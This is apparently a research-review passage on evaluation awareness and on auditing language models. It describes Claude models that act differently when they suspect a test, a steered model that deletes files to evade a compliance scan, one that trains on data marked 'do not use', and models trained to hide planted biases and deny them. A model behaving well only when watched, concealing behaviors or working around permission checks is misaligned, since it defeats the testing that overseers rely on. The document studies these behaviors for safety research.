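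The researchers then assembled 14 vectors to suppress. Besides the four features, they used six more found by less systematic methods, such as looking at which features were active when the model mentioned a test. These included "living in a simulation or dream" and "lessons or tests from fate or God". The other four vectors came from pairs of prompts. For example, the researchers subtracted the activations at the last token of "The following is a real scenario" from those at the last token of "The following is a fictional scenario". Another pair described a hypothetical situation and the current one. The last two vectors contrasted a prompt about an AI undergoing testing with one about an AI in an ordinary conversation, and with one that didn't mention testing.

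### What changed when Anthropic suppressed them

The researchers subtracted one vector at a time, at every token, and reran the tests. The table compares the results with those of the unsteered model and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, vectors suppressed | Misaligned, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0–5% for most vectors, 8–9% at most | About 11% |
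| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

Suppressing any of the vectors made the model mention testing significantly less often on the honeypots, but it led to misaligned actions for only some vectors. Mishra and colleagues cite the result as 8% for one vector.

In one scenario, an AI assistant has been sharing its company's techniques with students, and a compliance scan is about to uncover this. During a maintenance window, the assistant could delete the files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete anything and wrote that it would be open about what had happened. When the researchers suppressed the vector that contrasts testing with conversation, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Its usual response had not mentioned a test, so Anthropic treats the change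 as suggestive evidence that awareness the model doesn't express can affect its behavior.

The same response is also hard to interpret. The steered model deleted the files without any reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual when unsteered models misbehave in these scenarios. Steering may have removed its belief that it was being tested. But Anthropic also suggests that steering may have put the model into a mode of taking every available action, or made its reasoning worse. If so, the deletion looks more like poor judgment than a willingness to misbehave when it isn't being tested.

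The researchers also ran 50 longer conversations in which another AI model played the user and tried to draw out bad behavior. Suppressing the vector for "fake or suspicious content" or the one for fictional rather than real scenarios increased several kinds of concerning behavior. In one conversation, the model trained a content filter on real user data marked "do not use" while acknowledging that this broke the rules, which makes the behavior harder to attribute to poor reasoning. In general, the steered model complied more with harmful instructions and gave in to leading scenarios, but it didn't start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

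### What the random vectors rule out

To check whether any sufficiently strong push would make the model misbehave, the researchers also suppressed ten randomly chosen features at the same strength as the selected ones. This also reduced mentions of testing, though by less, and produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots.

The control matters because the increases were small. The researchers always took the model's most likely next token, so each prompt gave one response, and 8% means eight prompts. If steering made no difference, each prompt with a different outcome would be as likely to produce the misaligned response without steering as with it. The chance that all eight would do so with steering is then 1 in 256, but the researchers tried 14 vectors, so the chance of such a result for at least one of them could be as high as 5%. For a vector that produced three misaligned responses,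 the chance is 1 in 8 even before allowing for the other vectors. The ten random features produced no misaligned responses, which makes it much less likely that the largest increases were luck but gives less support to the increases of 1–3%.

The random features are also a better control for the other features than for the vectors made from pairs of prompts. The researchers gave every feature, including the random ones, the same length, but scaled the prompt-pair vectors by a separate constant, so those differed in length. Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by very different amounts. A more demanding control would match the vectors by their effect, for example by how much they change the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary text.

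Anthropic says that it tuned the strengths ad hoc, to get the largest visible effect without seriously degrading the text, and used a classifier to exclude garbled responses. Some tuning is understandable, since steering does nothing when it is too weak and produces nonsense when it is too strong. But the largest increase then comes from the edge of the range where the model still works, which is also where side effects are most likely. Reporting the rate of misaligned actions at each strength, along with the number of responses excluded, would help.

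### A vector that removes more than the suspicion

Random vectors can't test whether a selected vector also removes something else. Suppose a vector v is the average of a direction e that represents being tested and a direction m that represents ethical behavior:

v = ½(e + m).

The vector v might represent good behavior as well as the suspicion of being tested. Subtracting it would then weaken both, and misaligned actions would rise even if the model normally behaved just as well when it detected no test. Anthropic says it can't rule this out but considers it unlikely, because the pairs of prompts don't mention good or bad behavior and the texts that activate the features don't seem to be about ethics.

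That argument is fairly good for the vector that contrasts a test with a conversation. It is weaker for "fake or suspicious content", which responds to false statements and promotes words such as "fraud". A model that is less alert to fraud may well go along with a harmful instruction, in a test or elsewhere. The increases in the longer conversations were mostly of this kind.

The financial-crimes test is evidence against the idea that suppressing the vectors weakens ethical behavior in general. The model mentioned testing in only 10% of cases there, and suppressing the vectors never led to a misaligned action. A general weakening would probably have caused some misaligned actions in this test too. But the scenario may have given this model too little reason to misbehave, in which case even a version with weakened ethics would have passed.

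The researchers also repeated the experiment on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. Without steering, it mentioned testing less often than the final model and occasionally misbehaved. Under most steering vectors, it stopped mentioning testing altogether, and its misaligned actions rose more than the final model's, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. Since suppressing evaluation awareness can greatly increase misbehavior in a closely related model, weak steering alone is less likely to explain the small increases in the final model. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness probably accounts for some, but not all, of the improvement during training.

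### Do the vectors matter when nobody steers?

A vector can change behavior under steering without affecting ordinary runs, as happened with the planted pathways in GPT-2 and Pythia. The researchers therefore checked whether the four features predict natural variation in behavior. They used the earlier version because the final one mentioned testing too often, and they sampled ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots.

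Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features' activations distinguished aligned from misaligned ones better than chance, but only weakly. The researchers also tried using activations from the prompt alone, so that the features couldn't be reacting to what the model had written, and the prediction was weaker still. Anthropic says the features explain "a small but nonzero fraction" of the variation.

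The steering results need this kind of evidence because it comes from states that the model reaches by itself. But the features are only weakly connected with good behavior in ordinary runs, and most of the variation between responses comes from something else, which limits the claim. Anthropic also notes that recognizing a test might just remind a model of its ethical principles, which would be a simpler explanation than a model that hides its intentions.

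### What Anthropic found in later models

Anthropic included the same kind of experiment in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main finding in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Suppressing the representations modestly increased some misaligned behavior, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), but had little effect on other tests.

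Anthropic gave two interpretations of that result. Opus 4.6 might be more willing to take part in real-world misuse than its tests suggest. Or it might recognize misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, which it would also do with real requests. Testing the steered model predicts behavior in deployment better than the ordinary test if the first interpretation is right, and worse if the second is. Thezvi remarks that finding out which is right shouldn't be so difficult.

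One way would be to collect real attempts at misuse from ordinary traffic and measure the same representations on them. If the representations are about as active there as in the tests, they are part of the model's response to misuse, and suppressing them removes a defense the model would have had in deployment. If they are active only in tests, the first interpretation becomes much more likely. Comparing tests with ordinary harmless conversations wouldn't settle this, because the two also differ in whether they involve misuse.

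In Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, suppression again increased misaligned behavior, especially cooperation with misuse, according to AISTR's commentary *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic described the effects on behavior as modest so far. In the card covering Claude Mythos 5, from the same month, it reported that evaluation awareness was significant and that the model didn't always express it.

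METR (2026), an outside organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It agreed with the report that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply. Heidari and colleagues note that Google and OpenAI have also reported evaluation awareness in their models.

### Silencing the remark or removing the suspicion

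Steering that suppresses a model's suspicion that it is being tested might not remove its internal distinction between tests and real use. The easiest check is whether the model stops mentioning tests, but it could stop mentioning them and still respond to them as tests. Thezvi reports that steering Opus 4.6 reduced these mentions but had little effect on the model's unspoken awareness.

Heidari and colleagues studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a direction from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then measured how far each model's activations lay along this direction and had GPT-5.4 score, from 0 to 3, how clearly each response showed awareness of being tested.

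In the best layer of every model, the direction separated benchmark questions from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. But on individual prompts, it barely predicted which responses would mention a test. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in most models it was no better than with a random direction. The direction and these mentions could still be related, because at least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0, leaving little variation to predict. But the results show that the absence of such mentions is poor evidence that a model doesn't internally distinguish tests from real use.

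Steering nonetheless affected the remarks in all four steered models. The steps were large, and the strongest added a vector about as long as the activations. Pushing towards "evaluator" raised the average score by up to 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effects were irregular, and some combinations of layer and strength produced empty responses. Pushing towards "real user" didn't consistently lower the score, mainly because the score was already close to zero.

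These results show that steering along the direction can make the models talk about evaluation. They are weaker evidence that the direction controls what situation the models think they are in, since a vector made from the word "evaluator" might simply raise the topic. Heidari and colleagues also scored only the models' remarks, not whether the models behaved better or worse. For safety testing, it matters more whether steering towards "real user" brings out the behavior that real users would see.

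### A model whose deployment behavior is known

Nobody can check that for Claude, because nobody knows how it would respond to a real version of the honeypots. Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, avoided this problem by training a model to behave differently when tested. They chose a harmless behavior, using type hints, which are optional notes in Python code about the kind of data a variable holds.

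The researchers first trained the model on documents saying that it uses type hints in tests but not in deployment, and that it knows a certain cue always means a test. They then trained it to write type hints in test settings. They took their steering vector from the model before any of this training, so the vector couldn't reflect anything specific to type hints that the model learned from it. Steering with the vector made the trained model behave as if deployed, even when the prompt contained the cue.

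This is better evidence for the method than any of the Claude experiments, because the researchers could compare the steered behavior with the right answer. Using the earlier version is also realistic, since a developer could have a version of the model from before it learned to respond to tests. But the direction may change during training. In the two Olmo models, Heidari and colleagues found cosine similarities of only 0.72 and 0.83 between the directions before and after the model learned to follow instructions. Through the later stages of training, the similarity was at least 0.998. An early vector might miss part of what a later model uses, and a vector from late in training is likely to stay accurate for longer.

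A tester could also try to get the same effect by adding "You are talking to a real user" to the prompt. This is the obvious alternative to steering, since the vector can be made from the same sentence. But the model processes that sentence alongside the signs that point to a test, and if it has learned in training that a certain cue always means a test, the cue may outweigh the sentence. Steering changes the representation after the model has processed both.

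For a fair comparison, a researcher would use some tasks to choose the best of several prompts and the best of several steering vectors, then measure how closely each reproduces the known deployment behavior on new tasks. If the prompt matched that behavior as closely as the vector did, there would be little reason to steer.

The trained model is also an easier case than Claude. It learned a single rule linking tests to type hints, whereas Claude's good behavior in a honeypot may depend on many things it detects in the scenario. Much Python code omits type hints by default, so a vector that made the model's code slightly more careless might have the same effect as one that removed its awareness of the test. A second model, trained to use type hints everywhere, would separate these explanations. It should keep using them under steering if the vector only removes test awareness.

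### Controls for each reading

If steering increases misaligned actions, the test may have masked a tendency the model already had, or the vector may have created one. If the rate doesn't change, the model may have had no hidden tendency, or the steering may not have worked. Each explanation leads to a prediction that a tester can check.

| Result under steering | Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
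| More bad behavior | The model behaves well because it detects a test | Run a more realistic version of the test without steering and see whether bad behavior rises there too |
| More bad behavior | Any strong push has this effect | Steer with random vectors that change ordinary text by the same amount |
| More bad behavior | The vector also weakens caution or ethical judgment | Apply it to prompts that already look like real use, where it should change little |
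| No change | Good behavior doesn't depend on detecting a test | Use the same method on a model trained to behave differently when tested, where it should find the difference |
| No change | The steering didn't remove the suspicion | Measure awareness after steering with a probe built from different prompts |

The check on prompts that look like real use is the most informative for Claude, because the vector should have nothing to remove there. But subtracting a fixed amount from an activation that is already low pushes it below its natural range, which can cause side effects. A tester could instead set the activation along the vector to its average value on real conversations. If the vector represents only being tested, this should affect behavior in tests but leave it almost unchanged in real conversations.

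To check that the steering worked, a tester needs a measurement that the steering doesn't automatically change. If she subtracts v and then measures the activation along v at the same layer, the value will fall whether or not the model can still detect the test. She could instead train a new probe at a later layer, on different pairs of prompts, and see whether the probe can still tell steered tests from real use. As in the clamping experiments, she could also check whether later neurons stay within their range in real conversations.

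The trained model gives a way to measure how often steering misses something. Researchers could train several models to hide various behaviors during tests, some of them harmful, and several others that hide nothing. They would then know the right answers in advance, as researchers do when they audit models for planted behaviors, and could report how often steering reveals a hidden behavior and how often it produces bad behavior in a model that had none. Without these rates, a result like Sonnet 4.5's 8% can't be turned into a prediction about deployment, but it is a reason to test those scenarios more realistically, starting with the eight or nine prompts on which the steered model misbehaved.

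## Finding hidden behaviors with and without access to internals

Researchers can't check what Claude would do in a real version of a honeypot, but they can plant a behavior in a model and count how often an investigator finds it with each set of tools. They can also study behaviors whose causes an experiment can determine. Several groups have done one or the other since 2025. Most of the internal tools they compared only read activations, so only some of their results are relevant to interventions.

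### Fifty-six models that rarely confess

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's open-weight model, each to show one of 14 hidden behaviors. For example, some flatter every user, some quietly favor Russia's interests when they discuss policy, and some withhold information from users who might harm animals. They planted each behavior with either sample conversations that show it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to admit the behavior, either by example or with a harsher method that also penalizes confessions. Each combination of behavior, planting method and method of training against admission has one model.

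The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model until it had written 25,000 tokens, and then it had to make ten guesses. Another language model judged whether any guess matched the planted behavior. Over 16 runs per model, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone.

Three of the extra tools are behavioral tests that go beyond ordinary chat but don't use the model's activations. The agent could write the opening words of the model's reply (prefilling), have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue raw text without any chat format. None of these helped by itself. When a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts for each use of the tool, which the researchers call scaffolding, success rose sharply, to 58.0% with text continuation, 53.2% with user messages and 51.6% with prefilling.

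Five other tools used the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders listed the features active on 50 fixed prompts, the logit lens translated activations at a middle layer into likely next words, and activation oracles, which are language models trained for this task, described activations in plain English. The other two steered the model. On models that had learned their behavior from documents and been trained by example not to admit it, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the matching models that had learned their behavior from conversations, the change was about one percentage point. On the models with the harsher training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

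### Steering apart from reading

Those averages mix interventions with readings, and the two steering tools had quite different results. Each tool returned the model's normal reply to a question alongside a steered reply, produced by adding a vector at layer 40 at every token. The honesty vector was the difference between the activations on an honest reply and those on a deceptive reply. The prefill vector was the difference between the activations after an opening that tends to draw out a confession and those after a bland opening such as "I'd be happy to help with that."

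Honesty steering lowered the agent's overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Even on the group where internal tools helped most, the agent succeeded in about 29% of runs with honesty steering, 11 points less than with chat. The five internal tools averaged 46.9% on that group, so the other four must have averaged about 51%.

The transcripts suggest that this happened because models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the agent then spent its budget on false leads. This is a warning for the Claude experiments. Because researchers know which tendency they planted in these models, they can tell that a vector can draw a bad-sounding answer from a model that has no such tendency. The parallel is only partial, because these models made false confessions, whereas the steered Claude took misaligned actions.

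Prefill steering was one of the two strongest internal tools and beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviors. But its vector comes from the contrast between two openings, so it is meant to reproduce inside the network what an investigator can do by typing the opening. Scaffolded prefilling, which needs no access to activations, did well. The comparison is still slightly unfair to steering, because Sheshadri and colleagues gave only the black-box tools a helper that writes up to 100 prompts. A steering tool with the same helper might have done better.

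Among the reading tools, sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, though they helped in some cases. On one model with a planted skepticism towards laws that regulate AI, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the autoencoder, and 15 with scaffolded prefilling. The autoencoder showed features about regulation and criticism of government. On a model that cheats by writing code to fit the test cases, the autoencoder showed features for the input format of programming contests. This was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The success rates therefore depend on both how much a tool revealed and how well Haiku 4.5 used it.

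### When better prompting would have done the same

An agent that finds a behavior with an internal tool might also have found it by asking better questions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder. A tool can seem to extract something from inside the model when it only brings out what prompting would have revealed.

They put a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the questions and answers an investigator has seen, V any explanation the model has given, W the output of the internal tool, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor. Then

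Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already knows the rest. If I is 0.005, the tool can add at most 5 percentage points. If the model has already explained its rule correctly, I is zero and the tool adds nothing, however detailed its output. (A real predictor may overlook a rule in plain sight, so a tool could still help it.)

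The same reasoning applies to the number of questions. If D covered every possible input, it would determine every answer, and examining the internals could not improve predictions. For claims about behavior, access to internals can therefore only reduce the number of questions needed or replace questions that nobody can ask.

To measure the saving, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. A copy might be given ten facts about a car, such as its color, price and horsepower, and decide whether to buy it using a rule that depends on one to four of them. A third of the copies learned to explain their true rule, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false rule based on entirely different facts.

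Every agent saw the same ten inputs with the model's answers, plus at most one kind of extra information about those ten. One language model wrote a rule, and another applied it to the 90 remaining inputs. The agents did not choose the inputs, so none could gain by asking better questions. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, each uncertain by about two points either way.

| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
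|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Vote among decision trees (no language model, no internals) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the model for its reason worked best when the reason was true and made results worse when it was false. Relevance patching was the most reliable internal tool, but its gains were modest. The last row shows a program that collects decision trees consistent with the ten answers and combines their predictions by vote. It was designed for rules that are decision trees, a hint the other agents don't get, and with that hint it nearly matched relevance patching on the models with false explanations. So better reasoning about the same ten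 answers could have provided part of the gain from looking inside. With only three answers, relevance patching was about 10 points ahead of no extra information, and the gap narrowed as the number of answers grew.

No tool here changed an activation. Even relevance patching, despite its name, works from a modified backward pass, the calculation that training uses to trace an output back to its causes. Still, the two tools that helped come closest to an intervention. If Δ is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", and e is the initial vector of a token, the gradient score for that token is

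‖∂Δ/∂e‖,

which estimates how much the decision would shift if the vector changed slightly. Zhong and colleagues found that whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule explained a further 55.5% of the variation in the relevance-patching scores and 19.0% in the gradient scores, after allowing for which fact it was and what value it had. For the other tools, the figure was at most 2.3%. The logit lens mostly registered which fact it was looking at, whether or not the model used it. This supports the idea that estimating the effect of a change tells an investigator more than reading a state, but nobody in this comparison carried out the change.

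### Predicting what a prompt edit will do

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies behaviors that were not deliberately planted. Its pipeline, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of many prompts, looks for unexpected behavior, and has an agent investigate each case with 5 to 15 counterfactual prompt edits. Each edit changes one thing in the prompt, and the agent measures how often the behavior still occurs in 30 new responses. In one case, a Gemma model made a mistake in a function called randomNum, and the explanation was that the function's parameter names had misled it. If that is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the mistake, which anyone can test by running the model.

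The researchers then used the edits to test interpretability tools. A predictor agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and one proposed edit and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior. Some predictors could also make five calls to a tool that read the model's activations. The tool was an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which puts activations into words. All three had helped investigators in earlier games with planted behaviors, but here predictors with these tools did no better than a predictor that only read the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of predictor.

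The tools picked up some relevant information. For randomNum, one showed that the model was "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor see that the names caused the behavior. But other outputs missed what mattered or misled the agent. They usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behavior, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never indicated whether one caused the other.

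That is a good reason to doubt causal claims based on reading activations, and Karvonen and colleagues apply it to Anthropic's own practice. A system card might report that a model considered its workaround for a permission check legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it considered the workaround illegitimate, and reading the activations doesn't test that. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive until someone changes the prompt or the activations and observes the result. They also note that most of the behaviors in their test are simpler than those in system cards, and that a tool may do better on more sophisticated ones.

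CHIVE gives no evidence against interventions, because it excluded them. According to a footnote in the full paper, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), the tools were read-only because an agent that could change the prompt or the internals could obtain the answer directly. This is obviously true of changing the prompt, but it is exactly true of changing the internals only if the agent can patch in every activation from a run on the edited prompt, which amounts to running that prompt.

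### Are prompt edits the fairer rival?

Researchers often compare an internal tool with an agent that only chats with the model or reads a transcript. A counterfactual edit to the input is a stronger baseline because it is also an experiment, in which researchers change one thing and measure the effect. It also keeps the model in natural states, so it can't succeed through a pathway that is normally dormant.

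If the claim is about which part of a prompt drives a behavior, I think prompt edits are the right baseline, and patching or steering should have to beat them with the same number of model runs. The maze experiments support this comparison, since moving the cheese was more reliable than editing the channels that track it. CHIVE's edits need only 150 to 450 responses per investigation, but they can miss small effects. With 30 responses, the measured rate of a behavior that occurs half the time has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

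Edits to the input work less well when the claim is about what happens between the input and the output. Renaming the parameters of randomNum shows that the names matter, but not whether the model misunderstood the function or fell back on familiar code. Some hypotheses have no matching edit. To test whether a model got around a permission check because it thought doing so was legitimate, a researcher might add a sentence saying that it isn't, but the model could treat the sentence as a new instruction. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that a clean counterfactual is often hard to design. Steering has the same problem, because a vector for "legitimate" may represent other things too.

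A direct comparison would give one agent several hundred runs for prompt edits and another the same number for patching and steering, then test how well each predicts the effects of edits that neither had tried. None of these studies did this, but Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict how edits would change their own behavior, and the improvement carried over to a kind of test not included in training. A model that predicts itself well would be a third method to compare with the two agents, and querying it would take very little compute.

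### Steering against prompting

Other researchers have compared steering and prompting as ways to control a model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a study by several of the people who had worked on Alpaca's price comparisons, tried to make two Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters bring 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

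3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is zero if any rating is zero. An answer that does nothing but mention the bridge therefore scores nothing. For steering, the researchers chose the best of 14 strengths for each concept on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

The table also shows how well each method detected the concept in a text, measured by AUROC.

| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
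|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 (model as judge) |
| LoReFT, a form of fine-tuning | 0.741 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting beat every steering vector on average. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to about 1.07 on the larger one, while the best steering vector didn't improve. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT, the second-best method, as fine-tuning, but it is arguably an intervention on internals too, because it learns a change to the activations and doesn't change the model's weights.

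The linear probe detected concepts about as well as any other method but was among the worst at producing them. A direction that lets a researcher read a concept accurately can thus be nearly useless for putting that concept into the model's answers. This is one more reason to keep evidence from reading a model's internals separate from evidence from intervening on them.

The result is about controlling models, and it comes from tests on fairly small models in early 2025. It doesn't show that prompting is better at uncovering what a model hides. Anyone can prompt a model to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, but an auditor doesn't know which hidden behavior to ask for, and a model that suspects it is being tested may discount a prompt that says it isn't.

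Later results on steering in audits are mixed. Besides the two vectors in AuditBench, there is a test in *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026), which planted three biases in versions of Llama 3.1 8B that answer medical questions. One was a tendency to choose lower doses for Asian patients. An auditor agent tried to describe the bias in 163 models, and another language model scored the descriptions. Honesty steering helped the auditor find the racial bias, but it lowered the score by 0.21 for a bias towards aggressive treatment of young patients. So a vector with the same label can help or mislead an auditor depending on what the model is hiding, which the auditor doesn't know beforehand.

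### Finding a behavior and explaining it

In AuditBench, an investigator succeeds by naming the behavior. When the autoencoder features pointed to regulation, the agent asked the model about AI policy until its answers showed the bias. Those answers were the evidence, and the features only helped the agent choose its questions. A tool can be useful in this role even if its labels are loose or a steering vector works through a hidden pathway, since the agent can check its hunch by chatting with the model. A correct account of the heads that complete "John and Mary" sentences would not count as success in AuditBench.

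Pando comes closer to testing an explanation, because it also scores which facts an agent names in its rule. Among models without explanations, relevance patching led by 16.8 points on this measure, compared with 4.7 points on predictions. But the measure still covers only which inputs matter. Two networks could follow the same decision tree through different internal steps, as the networks that computed parity did, and get the same score.

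Planting a behavior can also leave traces that ordinary training would not. Text continuation did best on the AuditBench models trained on documents, with success rates above 80%, probably because a model trained on documents about its own quirk will write more of them. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the harsher training against confession, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. The strong results of black-box tools therefore depend on the planting method as much as the weaker results of internal tools do. About 11% of the examples in the original version of the harsher training mistakenly taught models to write the user's lines, so Sheshadri and colleagues had to retrain those models and repeat the experiments.

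Such side effects can change which tool looks good. Wang and colleagues found that the Pando models they re-examined had lost some of their ability to chat, and their reasoning no longer resembled the original model's. They retrained 80 of them with the same hidden rules and a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing its rule. This correlation suggests that some of the poor results for internal tools come from damaged test models, though the recovery may not have caused the improvement.

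No one planted the behaviors in CHIVE, but its test works only because anyone can run the edited prompt. Interventions should have the best chance of adding evidence beyond behavior where no investigator could find the right prompt. None of the 14 behaviors in AuditBench needs a secret cue. Mack's password-locked model needed a password to show its hidden ability, and a single steering vector recovered part of that ability without it.
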